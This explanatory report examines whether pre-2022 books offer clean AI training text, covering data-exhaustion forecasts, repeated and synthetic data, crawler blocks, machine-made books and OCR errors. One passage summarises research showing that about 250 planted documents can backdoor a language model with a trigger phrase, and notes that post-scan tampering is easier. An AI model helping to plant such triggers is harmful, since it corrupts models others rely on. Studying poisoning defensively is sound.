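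None of the definitions quite matches what a developer needs, which is to know where the content of a text came from. If a retired engineer remembers how an old railway signalling system worked and a chatbot turns her notes into an article, a detector will probably flag it, although its facts may exist nowhere else. The detector will probably not flag a chatbot's made-up biography that a blogger has retold in his own words. A more accurate detector would not help, because it would still classify text by its wording. A cutoff date of 2022 excludes both texts, along with everything people have written without AI help since then.

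## Whether usable human text is running out

The supply argument for buying old books needs its own evidence, because a lab with plenty of clean text might still need more for its next model. Much of the public discussion goes back to one forecast.

### The Epoch AI forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how much public human text exists and when a single training run would need all of it. The figures below come from their 2024 revision.

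They used the size of Google's index to estimate how many pages search engines can reach, then multiplied by the average text on a page (7,000 bytes) and divided by the bytes in a token (about 4):

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Each input is uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The estimate that accounts for this uncertainty has a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

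A lot of web text is too poor to be worth training on, and the researchers judged from filtering experiments that a developer could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss. They then multiplied the supply by between 2 and 5, because training on the same text more than once can be useful. With values near the middle of those ranges, 510 trillion × 20% × 3 is about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, calls this the "effective stock" and gives a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The well-known figure of 300 trillion therefore corresponds to something like 100 trillion distinct tokens, each counted about three times.

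The largest disclosed training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, which is the paper's estimate of the stock of usable human text by then.

Villalobos and colleagues averaged this projection with a second one based on computing power. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 operations per parameter per token, this gives D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is the number of operations. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. The combined forecast has a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

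Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used 5 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times it would have lasted only until 2025.

In the forecast, demand grows 2.4-fold every year, so even large errors in the estimated supply move the run-out date only a little. If the true stock is a third of the estimate, it runs out about 15 months earlier. If AI wrote a quarter of the stock, the share Visokay and colleagues found for pages in the August 2026 crawl, excluding that text brings the date forward by about four months. For the same reason, new sources of text can give developers only limited extra time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media posts and private messages would bring the total to roughly 3,000 trillion tokens before any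 filtering, and that using all of them would delay the date by about a year and a half. Using them would also be a serious breach of privacy.

The forecast has already been revised once. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. At the time, Epoch's researchers assumed that about half of this text came from edited sources such as books and scientific papers, and they put the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than edited collections did, and that repeating text did little harm. Both findings raised the estimate. The first also weakens the case for selling books as high-quality text, since the supposed shortage eased when researchers stopped treating books and papers as the standard.

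In April 2024, newspapers were still repeating Epoch's old date, though its revision was nearly ready. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that a Stanford study had just publicised Epoch's projection that the largest models could run out of new text within the year. The study's leader told her that he didn't expect companies to feel the shortage before the end of the decade.

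### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

If training sets had kept growing at Epoch's rate, the largest would have reached about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The training sets that developers have disclosed are much smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *K2-V2* (2025) gives around 12 trillion, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 19.7 trillion for a Korean-centred model. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, though other models' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) implies about 23 trillion, counting repeated text each time the model reads it.

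In November 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reported pretraining the largest model in a new family, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens. Most of the smaller models, including one with only 3.7 billion parameters, got 21.9 trillion. If a lack of text were the limit, the developers would probably have given the largest model at least as much as the smaller ones, so computing costs are a more likely explanation.

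*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, and grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Most of that is duplicate or poor text. Even so, the disclosed training sets are well below Epoch's estimate of about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, even counting their repeats and synthetic data.

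All these figures come from developers who publish their methods, but the companies that make the strongest models mostly don't. OpenAI did not report the size of GPT-4's training set, and Google did not report the size of Gemini Ultra's. A leading lab could be using several times as much text as K2-Horizon's developers did, which would put it much closer to the limit.

The slower growth could mean that developers no longer need much more text or that they can't find more worth using. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gives some reason to think that reduced need is part of the explanation. Developers have been moving computing power from pretraining to reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. The report cites an estimate that the model DeepSeek R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems for this stage and generated trillions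 of tokens of its own attempts at them.

### The value of repeated text

Until recently, most developers of large models trained on each document only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what further passes are worth by training more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. They summarised the results in a formula for effective data:

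effective data = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The result is the amount of fresh text that would train the model equally well. Four epochs means three repeats, so the effective data are

U + 15U(1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7U.

Four passes over one library are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 libraries of the same size.

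| Epochs | Worth in epochs of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token (fresh = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.89 | 0.36 |

In one of the largest tests, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on a single pass through 178 billion unique tokens. Under the formula, repeating a text can never make it worth more than 16 times its length. The researchers also found that adding computer code to the mixture could double the effective amount of text, even on tests that involved no code.

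In the formula, every extra pass over the data helps at least a little, but in practice too many passes make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this themselves in runs of 44 epochs, where the loss began to rise partway through.

Newer measurements suggest that repeated text loses value sooner than the 2023 formula predicts. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, instead of inferring the value from a fitted formula. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one, but the value fell quickly after that. The average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula predicts that this takes about 25 epochs.

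Repeated text was also worth less to larger models when the amount of distinct text stayed the same. With a billion distinct tokens, four epochs were worth about 3.4 epochs of fresh text for a model with 59 million parameters but only 2.8 for one with a billion. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse. Loss was also higher when a model went over one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next than when the repeats were spread out.

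Most of Chai and Xiong's models had only 23 million to 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to a commercial model. But the results still support repeating text a modest number of times. After about five and a half epochs, when a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, the developer has the equivalent of 3.25 epochs of fresh text, which is close to the factor of three in the middle of Epoch's range.

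In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when computing power is unlimited. They expected this situation to become normal, because the computing power used for pretraining was growing about fourfold a year, while the text on the web was growing by only about 3% a year. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, roughly 2,000 books. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text.

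Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by steadily pulling the model's parameters towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. The researchers estimate that the two changes together get as much from 200 million tokens as the usual method gets from 5.17 times as much text. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the group's advantage.

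At Epoch's rate of growth, a fivefold saving in text would postpone exhaustion by almost two years, but it would take a lot of computing power. The prediction that the saving holds for larger amounts of text comes from extending a trend line, and no one has shown it for trillions of tokens.

### Synthetic data as a planned supply

Developers now add large quantities of model-written text to pretraining. Models generated 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens prepared for Solar Open, and the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. This is hard to reconcile with the July reports of a search for text free of AI writing. At least some developers object only to AI text that they haven't chosen themselves.

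K2-V2's developers were more careful with synthetic data, limiting it in pretraining and using more of it in a later stage. They generated about 950 billion words of questions and answers from real documents because they believed synthetic text works when it comes from an existing source.

Nvidia used a similar method to get more training text from old web crawls. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company had previously rephrased only the best pages in Common Crawl. It then used five prompts to rewrite pages of the next quality level from 110 snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Its researchers also translated pages from nine languages into English, but noticed too late that their quality filter was giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk.

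The move to rewriting second-tier pages is some of the better evidence that good text is scarce, since a developer with plenty of excellent English pages would have had less reason to do it. However, Nvidia's researchers rewrote pages from crawls they could already download and did not need any new human writing.

Synthetic text can also fill gaps in particular subjects. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic legal texts to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average accuracy on a set of legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7. According to SRF, law was one of the subjects that brought buyers to German second-hand bookshops. A lab that wants better answers to legal questions therefore has an alternative to buying second-hand books, although synthetic text is unlikely to teach a model the history of a local court it has never read about.

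Controlled tests such as Kang and colleagues' generally support rephrasing, but they are small compared with commercial training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically compared rephrasing methods using models with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on about 21 billion tokens. By default, half of those tokens were original text and half were rephrased. Solar Open's training set was more than 900 times as large.

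Language models can already generate enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. Getting something new into that text is harder. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, a model can try many solutions and keep the correct ones, some of which no person had written down. Rephrasing a page gives the next model more chances to learn its content, but it can't recover anything the author left out.

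Some developers combine repetition with synthetic data. The table for the German and English model lists three passes over some sets of real code, two over synthetic code, and five over one set of mathematical exercises.

Hiring people to write would avoid these limits but cost far too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

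### Blocked crawlers and quality filters

Publishers have made part of the web harder to use. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 websites used in three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to track changes since 2016. They counted a token as restricted by robots.txt if its site completely blocked the crawler of at least one of several AI developers or web archives.

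In mid-2023, such sites held about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora. By April 2024, after OpenAI and Google had introduced crawlers that sites could block by name, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and it was nearly 45% for news sites in this group. Longpre and colleagues predicted that by April 2025 another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would become restricted, and another 7 to 11 points among the sites that supplied the most text.

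The blocks affected some companies far more than others. Among the largest sites in C4, those blocking OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's ordinary search crawler. Restrictions in terms of service covered more text, about 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore them.

These restrictions barely change Epoch's forecast. Losing 7% of the stock brings the date forward by about a month, and losing 45% by about eight months. These figures probably understate the effect of losing news sites and forums, because those sites contain a lot of recent human writing. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect the blocks to shift towards the websites of shops and organisations.

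Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove text it has already copied. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), an audit of a large collection of images and captions taken from Common Crawl, found about 353,000 robots.txt files that mention Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl respects such files, so the researchers suspect that many owners added the rule after it had archived their pages. The restrictions therefore mainly reduce the supply of new text, and a lab with old crawls keeps the older text unless a court orders otherwise.

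Quality selection removes much more text than blocking does. Epoch's range for the share of the web kept runs from 10% to 40%, and moving from the low end to the high end quadruples the stock and delays exhaustion by about 19 months. The 10% figure comes from an experiment in which researchers got the best model by discarding half of a corpus that earlier filters had already cut to a fifth of its original size. But the cutoff is partly the developer's choice, and as good text becomes scarce, a lab can accept slightly worse text or rewrite it, as Nvidia did.

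### Claims that the text has run out

Some prominent developers have said the limit is already here. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. A month later Elon Musk, who was running the AI company xAI, said developers had used up practically all human knowledge for training in 2024.

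Neither gave figures, and their statements, taken literally, are hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of the stock and with the size of the training sets that developers disclose. The statements are more plausible if they refer only to the best text, or if they mean that labs can no longer improve their models simply by collecting more pages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was less worried in 2023, when he estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt progress from scaling.

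Epoch AI has become more pessimistic about how long public text will last, but less worried about the consequences of running out. *AI in 2030* says training runs could plausibly exhaust general public text before 2027, but predicts that synthetic data and multimodal data (images, audio and video) will keep training growing until 2030. Under some assumptions, multimodal data would increase the public supply tenfold or more. This is far from certain, because it depends on how many tokens of text an image or a second of video is worth, and the 2024 paper concluded that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

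Reaching the limit would also not stop progress immediately. In a simple model that Epoch published with its 2024 forecast, a lab stuck at 300 trillion tokens could keep improving its AI models by adding parameters. The gains would level off at about what 100 times more computing power would produce with unlimited text.

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, compared the demand for text to a "literal gold rush" in an article carried by Fortune (2024). But old text remains available for every new model, so running out of new text means only that the next training run can't be much larger than the last one.

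A separate debate concerns data for teaching AI systems to do whole jobs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* predicts that a lack of data will slow progress significantly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that AI researchers, or AI systems doing their work, could invent methods that learn from far fewer examples. The missing data are mostly records of people at work, which old books would do little to supply.

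Ordinary text is already scarce in some languages. Solar Open's developers call the scarcity of good Korean text a fundamental challenge and cite it as a reason for generating so much of their own. Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2023 that filtering a large multilingual web collection left only about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, about as much as a thousand books contain. A few thousand unscanned books would be a substantial addition for such a language, regardless of how much AI text is on the web.

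## Whether a pre-2022 book is clean, and stays clean once scanned

ISBNdb's phrase "structurally guaranteed" is nearly right about the physical book. A copy printed in 1994 contains no chatbot text, and nobody can edit it now. But newer text can get in when a bulk buyer chooses titles, usually from a list, and when software turns the pages into the file a model trains on.

### What a printed date proves

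The date on a copyright page is normally the year the publisher issued that edition, which may not be the year the copy was printed. Print-on-demand companies make each copy after a customer orders it, from a file that the publisher can replace. A copy of a 2015 title could therefore be printed in 2026 with a new foreword or a revised chapter. Some of these printers put the date of manufacture on the last page, so a buyer can check it in the copy itself but not from a list of ISBNs. The text of a reprint can also be older than the edition. A 2010 paperback of an 1890 travel book is clean, but a lab may already have the text.

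Catalogue dates can be unreliable, as researchers who train models only on old text have found. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They say later text gets in through modern documents with wrong dates and old documents with introductions or footnotes added later.

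Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked 298,102 Polish documents, nearly all of them catalogued as published between 1800 and 1918, and found the name Hitler in 331. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, mostly because of signs that they were newer. Thirteen of these came from a lending collection of modern editions, and the catalogue's date field had not revealed any of them. Late dates in the text were not reliable evidence either, since OCR had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan described in 1908 did run until 1968. Eleven volumes of Proust stayed in the corpus although their Polish translation dates from the late 1930s, because the library had classified them by the period of the original work, not the translation.

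Wrong dates are much less of a problem with a cutoff of 2022. A 1950 book catalogued under 1910 would contaminate a model meant to know nothing after 1918, but it is still free of AI text. The only harmful errors are those that date a recent book to before 2022, such as listing a new translation under the original's date. These errors are probably most common close to the cutoff, and at least one buyer wanted books from those years. According to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, a list of 3,001 ISBNs that a Dutch bookseller received in 2026 consisted mostly of titles from 2020 and 2021, from academic publishers such as Routledge and Elsevier.

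### Machine-made books before 2022

A correct publication date doesn't prove that a person wrote the book, because programs were producing books decades before ChatGPT. In 1993 an American publisher published *Just This Once*, a romance novel that the programmer Scott French wrote with software designed to imitate the novelist Jacqueline Susann. Its two small print runs totaled 35,000 copies.

Philip M. Parker, a marketing professor at the business school INSEAD, has produced far more. His programs collect public information on a subject and arrange it in a template, often as a book of about 150 pages. *Philip M. Parker*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing schemes, puts his output at more than 200,000 titles. They include guides to diseases, crossword books and *The 2009-2014 World Outlook for 60-milligram Containers of Fromage Frais*. Few of these titles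 were printed. About 95% of orders were delivered electronically, and the rest were printed one at a time. Proffitt, of the library organisation OCLC, found 7,914 Parker publications in library collections, about 4% of the total Parker reported.

Other companies made books out of Wikipedia. One of them, Books LLC, mainly sold printed collections of Wikipedia articles. Publishers Weekly reported 224,460 titles from the company in 2009, compared with the 288,355 that Bowker, which compiles publishing statistics, projected for all traditional American publishers that year. A program assembled these books, but people wrote the articles, so the text is clean in ISBNdb's sense. There is little reason to buy the books, though, because anyone can download Wikipedia for free.

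Reprints were even more numerous. In 2010 American companies produced about 3.08 million titles, only 316,480 of them traditional, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Production By The Numbers* (2011). Three companies, which mostly reissued old books, produced nearly 87% of the total, according to figures reproduced by Price (2011). One of them, General Books, printed text that OCR software had extracted from scans. A lab that bought and scanned one of its paperbacks would be running OCR on the output of OCR. These are counts of titles and do not show how many copies the companies sold, as Publishers Weekly (2010) pointed out about the previous year's figures.

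The press release *Springer Nature publishes its first machine-generated book* (2019) announced Beta Writer's *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019), a survey of battery research that an algorithm had compiled by summarising journal articles. The book also came out in hardcover. The publisher left the text unedited to show what the software could and couldn't do.

OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so authors could have used them in books printed before 2022. Few probably did, because GPT-3 had a waiting list until November 2021 and a book often takes a year or more from manuscript to print. Machine translation may have contributed more text, since fluent translation software was widely available several years earlier.

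There seems to be no published count of machine-made text in older books, so any estimate is rough. If traditional American publishers issued about 300,000 titles a year from 2000 to 2021, they issued about 6.6 million. Parker's 7,914 library titles equal about 0.1% of that, and all 200,000 of his reported titles equal about 3%. The lower figure is probably closer to what a buyer would find second-hand, because so few of the other titles ever existed on paper. Even with other compilers and some undisclosed use of GPT-3, the machine-made share is probably below 1%, and close to zero for books from before 2000. Pre-2022 books are therefore not guaranteed to be clean, but they are much cleaner than any recent web crawl.

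### From paper to training text

Cutting off a book's spine and scanning the loose pages is faster and cheaper than carefully scanning the bound book, according to The Next Web. Flat pages are also easier to read. In *CHURRO* (2025), a study of text recognition on historical documents, a letter bound into a volume produced many errors near the spine, where the page curved. But once the spine is cut, the operator can't go back to the same copy if two pages stuck together or an image came out blurred.

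Software then finds the blocks of text on each page image, divides them into lines and recognises the characters. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) describes separate programs for these three steps, applied to Russian print from the eighteenth century. The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate:

CER = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct text.

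The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words instead of characters. The Russian recogniser reached a CER of 1.83% after training on 495 pages from the same collection, a lower error rate than general-purpose OCR usually achieves on such material.

Scanned text can have a low character error rate and still be badly scrambled. Kocur drew 20 passages of about 400 characters from the scanned Polish documents and tried to correct them by hand. The 11 passages that could be corrected had a character error rate of 0.68% and a word error rate of 4.71%. The other nine could not be corrected, for instance because the software had mixed the lines of two columns or included a fragment of a neighbouring article. Most of the documents are periodicals, so ordinary books with one column per page should have fewer of these errors.

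The next step is to remove what doesn't belong to the running text. Kocur's program rejoined words hyphenated at line ends and deleted page numbers, web addresses and lines in which too few of the words consisted of letters. This cut 16.1% of the bytes. It also thinned out tables and price lists, since the lines that failed the letter test held 52% of all the digits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, also had to delete ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names that modern libraries had added to old books. They mention another model, trained on nineteenth-century London texts, whose output still includes "Digitized by Google". Such additions are newer than the books but aren't AI text, and simple rules catch many of them.

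Developers also look for duplicates, because another scan of the same book may already be in the corpus. A common method compares the sets of five-word sequences in two documents. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. Kocur treated a similarity of 0.8 or more as a match and removed 418 documents, which made up 0.2% of the text.

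OCR errors make this method miss copies. Suppose two scans of the same edition each get 4.71% of the words wrong, independently and at random. A five-word sequence survives one scan intact with probability 0.9529⁵, or about 79%, and survives both with probability 62%. The similarity is then

0.62 / (2 − 0.62) ≈ 0.45,

which is far below the threshold. Real errors are less random than this, and Kocur found copies of the same newspaper issue that scored about 0.75, but those escaped too. A lab that wants to avoid paying for text it already has should compare titles and editions before it buys.

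### Words that are not on the page

Older OCR programs mostly make mistakes that are easy to spot. Levine and colleagues reproduce a machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that has "Emerald Cit4" instead of "Emerald City".

Many newer text-recognition systems are vision-language models, which take in a page image and generate text by predicting likely words, as chatbots do. This helps with smudged words, but the model can also substitute a likely word for the printed one. When a model tested for *CHURRO* couldn't read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, it produced text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

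Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 text-recognition systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the Uruguayan dictatorship. The table shows the vision-language models with the lowest median and the lowest mean character error rate (CER), along with two older programs, the best-performing one and the widely used Tesseract.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
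|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | Vision-language model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| DocTR | Older OCR program | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Tesseract | Older OCR program | 11.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen's mean is so much higher than its median because it did very well on most pages and failed badly on a few. In the worst cases, models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same few tokens over and over.

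Other errors hardly affected the scores. Models added people to lists of names and replaced one person or country with another, usually where the image was easy to read. They also made up words for patches with no readable text, even when prompted to mark such places as illegible and not invent anything. Swapping one six-letter surname for another changes at most 0.3% of the characters on a 2,000-character page. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) likewise warns that a low CER doesn't rule out systematic errors that matter to scholars. Gardella and colleagues give examples of invented text but don't report how often it occurred, and poor microfilm is much harder to transcribe than a clean modern paperback.

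*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) tested five vision-language models on printed books. On Ancient Greek, the best of them tied with Kraken, an older kind of program trained on similar books, at a median character error rate (CER) of 4.1%. On Arabic, Kraken had a CER of 3.1% and the best vision-language model 10.5%. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text. One did so on 1 of the 90 Greek pages, and each of the five did so on 0.1% to 1.5% of the Arabic lines.

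To test whether the vision-language models were copying the letters on the page or predicting likely words, the researchers made page images of texts with some of the letters scrambled. A program that copies what is on the page should transcribe nonsense almost as accurately as real words. The character error rate rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points for the older programs and by 10.5 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models. The vision-language models may have been turning nonsense back into plausible words, although the researchers note that unfamiliar letter sequences may simply be harder for them to recognize.

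Words that a model makes up while transcribing a book are AI text, whatever the date on the title page. Levine and colleagues found that vision-language OCR tended to put modern facts into their pre-1931 texts, and they are building their own system to avoid this. Invented words are probably a small part of a well-printed book. Even if every error on a typical page in the Uruguayan test were an invention, the best system would still have copied about 98% of the characters correctly. But a fluent invention is much harder to find than a garbled word like "Cit4", because a spellchecker would accept it.

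A lab could run an older program on the same page images and check where the two outputs differ. Gardella and colleagues see promise in combining systems, because the two types may fail in different places. The lab would need to keep the images, which are all that remains of the copy once the paper is gone.

### Correcting and rewriting scans

A lab can also use a language model to repair the OCR output. If the model receives only the text, it can't check its corrections against the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this on the output of their seven systems. It significantly reduced errors for four in Greek and significantly increased errors for six in Arabic. A corrected file may therefore read better but be less faithful to the book, so a careful lab would first test the method on hand-checked pages in each language.

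Rewriting changes the text much more. Nvidia already rephrases web pages for pretraining, and a lab could do the same with scanned books. The result would be synthetic data, with the author's content in a model's wording. It may still be useful for training, since Kang and colleagues got good results from mixing rephrased pages with ordinary ones. But a lab that trained only on the rewritten version would lose the human prose that ISBNdb was advertising, and might lose unusual facts if the model "corrected" them. Keeping the original transcription in the corpus as well would avoid most of these losses.

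### Deliberately planted text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the kind of data poisoning that ISBNdb warned about. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain phrase.

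The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would be impractical for a big model.

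ISBNdb applied this result to corpora of trillions of tokens, but the largest corpus in the experiments held 260 billion. The number of documents needed may stay about the same in bigger runs, though Souly and colleagues did not test that. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

An attacker has to put the text where a developer will collect it. Anyone can publish a web page, but a book printed in 1994 is a very poor place for such text, because its author had no reason to write for language model training and nobody can now change the copies on people's shelves. ISBNdb was right on this point about the printed books themselves.

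Some of the protection comes from print rather than age. A printed page preserves only the visible shapes of characters, and OCR converts those into ordinary letters, so the disguised characters some authors use against scrapers would probably also fail in a book from 2025. A visible planted sentence would survive scanning, but the attacker would have to get enough copies printed and included in the lab's orders.

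Tampering with the files after scanning would be easier. A lab that bought finished text from a supplier, without the page images, would have little way to tell whether someone had added a few hundred passages.

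## How much text old books hold and what it adds to a model

The 3 million books in GeekWeek's July report probably hold between 0.15 trillion and 0.74 trillion tokens, which is 1% to 5% of the text in a large training run. That is far too little to replace the web, so the case for buying the books depends on how much more a model learns from a book than from the same amount of web text. Nonfiction books had a modest advantage in published tests, but those tests used fairly recent books and small models.

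### Tokens per book

The best-documented count comes from Harvard. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, describe 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google scanned from the university's libraries. Together they hold 242 billion tokens, so the average is

242 billion / 983,004 ≈ 246,000 tokens per volume.

At that length, 3 million books hold about 0.74 trillion tokens. In 2010 Google estimated that the world had about 130 million distinct books, which would hold about 32 trillion tokens.

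Harvard's average is probably too high for the books in the July reports. Harvard's scanned volumes have about 390 pages each, and some are issues of a periodical bound together. A minority of very long volumes also pulls up the average, since only about 63% of the volumes with text have more than 100,000 tokens. More than half of the text is in languages other than English, which usually take more tokens per word. The total for Harvard's scanned collection was 248 billion or 311 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

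Norwegian books give a much lower average. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) used 492,281 of those still under copyright. These held 18.1 billion words, or about 37,000 each, which is about 49,000 tokens at four tokens for every three words. A national library collects nearly everything, including very short books, so this average is probably too low for scholarly works.

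The German dealer whom SRF interviewed said the buyers wanted nonfiction published since 1970. A reasonable guess seems to be 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, per book.

| Average tokens per book | 3 million books | 130 million books |
|---|---|---|
| 49,000 (Norwegian average) | 0.15 trillion | 6.4 trillion |
| 100,000 (a 75,000-word book) | 0.30 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 246,000 (Harvard average) | 0.74 trillion | 32 trillion |

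The number of books is at least as uncertain as their length, because it comes from the dealer's guess in June. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) reported in December that mass orders were still reaching sellers in several countries, so the total could now be well above 3 million.

### Share of a training set

K2-Horizon's developers trained their largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Three million books of 100,000 tokens each would supply 2% of that in one pass. Four passes would raise the share to about 8%, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that text repeated four times is almost as useful as fresh text.

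Developers have long used books in roughly these proportions. A table in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts books at 16% of the training data for GPT-3 and 4.5% for Meta's first Llama model. Matching GPT-3's share in a run of 15.1 trillion tokens would take 2.4 trillion tokens of book text, or 24 million books used once or 6 million used four times. Matching Llama's share would take 1.7 million books used four times. A few million volumes would therefore let a lab keep books at about their old share as its training sets grow, which is a plausible aim whether or not the web contains AI text.

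But books would do little to postpone data exhaustion. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, with demand growing 2.4-fold a year. Adding 0.3 trillion tokens delays the run-out date by

ln(1 + 0.3/100) / ln(2.4) ≈ 0.0034 years,

or a little over a day. Scanning all 130 million books would gain about seven weeks at 100,000 tokens per book, and just under four months at Harvard's average.

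Books matter much more for languages with little text online. The Norwegian books hold nearly half as many words as the researchers' entire base corpus, which included web pages, code and text in English and other Scandinavian languages. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that Harvard's collection has more than 100 million tokens in each of 45 languages. The filtered web supplied only about 100 million tokens each for Basque and Slovenian.

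### Duplicates and earlier scans

A lab would already have some of this text. Google counted a hardback and a paperback of the same text as two books in its total of 130 million, so the number of distinct texts is smaller.

Cargnelutti and colleagues looked for near-duplicate volumes in Harvard's collection. They gave each volume a short fingerprint calculated from overlapping seven-character sequences and grouped volumes whose fingerprints matched. They rejected matches if the volumes were in different languages or their lengths differed by 15% or more. This left 41,366 near-duplicates, or 3.84% of the collection. The method was 97% accurate in a manual check of 100 groups, although it may have missed copies with many OCR errors.

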